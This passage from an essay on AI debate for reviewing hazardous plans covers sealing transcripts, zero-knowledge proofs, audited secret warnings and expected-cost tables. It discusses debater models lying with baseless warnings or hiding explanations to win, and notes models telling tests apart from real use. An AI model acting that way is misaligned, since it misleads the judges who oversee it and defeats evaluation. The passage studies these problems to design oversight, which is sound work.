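Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the non-profit that published Carter and Butchello's proposal, makes a related suggestion about the large datasets that developers will use to train biological AI models. She recommends matching access and security to the risk of the data instead of making all of it open or all of it closed. It is still unclear whether such controls would have to cover only data about human pathogens or much more of biology.

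Debate transcripts would need the same kind of sorting. Sealing all of them would deprive developers of thousands of harmless explanations about solvents and oxygen alarms that would help future debaters warn people about accidents. Sealing only the dangerous ones would require someone who can recognise them to read them first.

Sealing works for reviews of real plans but not for debates used in training. A debater trained on a verdict also learns from the explanation that won it, and deleting the transcript afterward doesn't undo that learning. It is safer to train debaters on accident hazards from published sources and keep misuse hazards for sealed reviews. Nobody knows how well skill at explaining accident hazards carries over to misuse hazards.

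An advantage of sealing a transcript is that the developer can open it later if the hazard becomes less serious, for example because a treatment appears. Nobody can recall a transcript that thousands of people have already read, even if the hazard becomes more serious.

### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. If the buckets in each pair match, Alice pours one bag into each bucket of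 the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. Equal totals mean that the bags held the same number, but Bob doesn't know how many marbles were already in the last two buckets, so he learns almost nothing else about the bags.

If the bags were unequal, Alice could prepare one uneven pair of buckets to hide the difference. Her trick would work only if Bob left that pair until last, which has a one in ten chance. If they repeated the procedure three times, her chance of fooling him every time would be one in a thousand.

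Inspectors who verify nuclear disarmament have the same problem as Bob, because they need to know that a warhead is genuine but its owner will not let them learn the design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes comparing the warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as authentic. The owner secretly loads two sets of detectors with a negative image of the reference warhead. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the one being tested. A neutron beam then adds each warhead's image to the negative. If the tested warhead is genuine, its image and the negative cancel out.

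An owner with a fake warhead could load one set of detectors to match it, but the inspector might use that set on the reference warhead and expose the trick. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Earlier proposals measured the warhead and hid the results inside a computer, which someone might tamper with or spy on, whereas these detectors never record the design.

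The 2014 proposal relied on calculations. According to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later showed that they could compare objects this way without revealing sensitive information about them.

The method suits warheads because "these two objects are the same" is a precise statement with a test that both sides accept. Most hazard explanations contain no such statement. To prove that the capped bottle will burst, the debaters would need an agreed procedure for calculating the result from the ingredients, the temperature and the type of bottle. They would also need an equivalent of the reference warhead. Glaser and colleagues note that mathematicians can turn any mathematical proof into a zero-knowledge proof, but add that it is far from clear that such methods can be useful in the real world.

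SecureDNA meets this requirement because biologists first did the difficult work of converting the question "Is this DNA dangerous?" into a search for exact matches with a prepared list. The cryptography protects the list and the DNA order, but it can't correct mistakes about what belongs on the list.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the evidence for a statement but not the statement itself. An attacker who proves that "one employee can change bank details and approve the payment" reveals the mechanism by stating the claim. The method is more useful to the defender, who could prove that no employee holds both permissions without revealing the staff list.

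Finally, the proof covers the calculation but not the facts that go into it. In the liquid nitrogen example, a debater could prove that the oxygen would fall below 19.5% without disclosing the size of the room or the flask. The judge would still have to trust that the figures were right and that the formula applied to this room.

### Warnings without a reason

An attacker may claim that even a class-level reason would be too dangerous to give. This will sometimes be true, but a dishonest attacker can make the same claim. As with bare highlights, judges cannot safely accept all of these unexplained warnings or ignore them all.

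An honest secret warning can also be wrong, as the one about botulinum toxin H was.

The simplest remedy is to refer every secret warning to a cleared judge, to whom the attacker must give its full explanation. If the attacker refuses to explain the warning even to that judge, it has provided no evidence, and the reviewer should treat the warning as a highlight with no explanation. Referral lets somebody investigate the warning, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether to believe the attacker. But it is slow, and if the attacker can make referrals without penalty, it can refer every plan and keep the cleared judge too busy to examine any of them properly.

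Random audits need fewer cleared judges. Suppose the attacker gains 1 point when a secret warning stops a plan and loses *K* points when an audit finds the warning baseless. If auditors examine a share *a* of the warnings and always recognise a baseless one, lying loses points on average when

a > 1 ÷ (1 + K)

Auditors have to examine more than 10% of secret warnings if the penalty is 9 points, and more than half if it is 1 point. If they recognise only 80% of baseless warnings, the 10% threshold rises to 12.5%.

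A heavy penalty can also deter an honest attacker from giving a warning it isn't certain about. Suppose auditors examine 15% of the warnings, and the attacker loses 9 points whenever an audited warning turns out to be wrong. A deliberate lie loses half a point on average, but a sincere warning also loses points on average unless it has more than a one in three chance of being right. That threshold is too high for a hazard that could kill someone. The auditor should therefore ask whether the attacker had good grounds for its warning, and penalise it only if it had none. The scientists who studied the toxin would have escaped a penalty, since they had run laboratory tests before making their claim.

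Attackers should receive a separate, smaller penalty for unnecessary secrecy. An attacker might be right that the capped bottle will burst but have no good reason to hide the explanation, which anyone can find in a published table. Without this penalty, attackers would have an incentive to hide even true explanations, because the defender can't dispute an explanation it can't see.

Audits work best in training, where a debater takes part in thousands of debates and the average penalty shapes what it learns. They do much less to protect a single real plan. If auditors examine 15% of secret warnings, the reviewer has to rule on the other 85% without knowing whether those warnings have any basis. When the stakes are high, every secret warning should go to a cleared judge, and a second cleared judge from another organisation could rehear a random sample.

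### The expected cost of each method

The methods can be compared by their expected cost per plan:

cost = p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fB + H

Here *p* is the chance that the step is dangerous, *d* is the share of dangerous plans that the judge detects, and *f* is the share of safe plans that the judge blocks. *L* is the loss from approving a dangerous plan and *B* is the benefit lost by blocking a safe one. *H* is the expected harm from leaked information.

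Suppose that *p* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *B* = 100. These values, and all those in the table, are invented.

| What the attacker discloses | d | f | Cost of dangerous plans approved | Cost of safe plans blocked | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A highlight only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50 | 27 | 0 | 77 |
| A class-level reason | 0.7 | 0.15 | 30 | 13.5 | 2 | 45.5 |
| A full explanation, openly | 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 4.5 | 50 | 64.5 |
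| A full explanation to a cleared judge | 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 4.5 | 3 | 17.5 |
| Nothing, and the judge blocks every plan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The open explanation leads to much better verdicts than the class-level reason, but its leaks add more loss than the better verdicts prevent. The cleared judge reaches the same verdicts with far fewer leaks. Blocking every plan has the highest loss in the table, though slightly less than approving every plan, which would have a loss of 100.

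For an ordinary safety hazard such as liquid nitrogen, *H* is zero because the information is already public. The full open explanation then costs 14.5 and is the best choice. A cleared judge could at best match this figure, and the formula leaves out the time and money that clearance takes. With the original values, a company could spend up to 28 per plan on a cleared judge before the class-level reason became cheaper.

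*H* is the hardest value to estimate because it can depend on probabilities too small for any experiment to tell apart. The figure of 50 for an open explanation could represent a 0.005% chance of a loss of 1,000,000. If the true chance were ten times smaller, *H* would be 5, and the open explanation's total expected loss would be 19.5, well below that of the class-level reason. If the chance were ten times larger, the total would be 514.5, far more than that of blocking everything.

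Many organisations avoid such calculations by sorting risks into a grid of likelihood and severity. RAND's framework uses a grid with five levels of each, but RAND warns that the lowest level of likelihood can include both a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance. For a loss of 1,000,000, the expected harm is 100 at the first probability and 10,000 at the second. RAND therefore recommends a direct calculation for events that are very unlikely but very serious.

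The detection rate and the false alarm rate are easier to measure, at least for accident hazards. The hidden-hazard test proposed earlier would measure both, but its results may not carry over to debaters that behave differently when they know they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models distinguish tests from real use more often than before.

The results also depend heavily on *p*, the chance that a step is dangerous. If *p* were 0.01 instead of 0.1, approving every plan without review would have an expected loss of only 10. A review based on class-level reasons would have an expected loss of 19.85, mostly because it would block so many safe plans. The cleared judge would bring the expected loss to 8.95, barely less than with no review. A laboratory can estimate *p* for its own staff from past accidents and near-misses. A company that accepts plans from strangers has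 no such record, and the people most likely to submit a dangerous plan have reason to make it look like the others.

The benefit lost by blocking a safe plan is usually the easiest figure to find, because the plan's author will readily supply it, though probably with some exaggeration. Lewis and colleagues recommend caution when the degree of hazard is uncertain, because underestimating it usually has worse consequences than overestimating it. In a debate over a possible misuse hazard, this favours giving the reviewer a class-level reason first and moving to a cleared judge only if the reviewer still can't decide.
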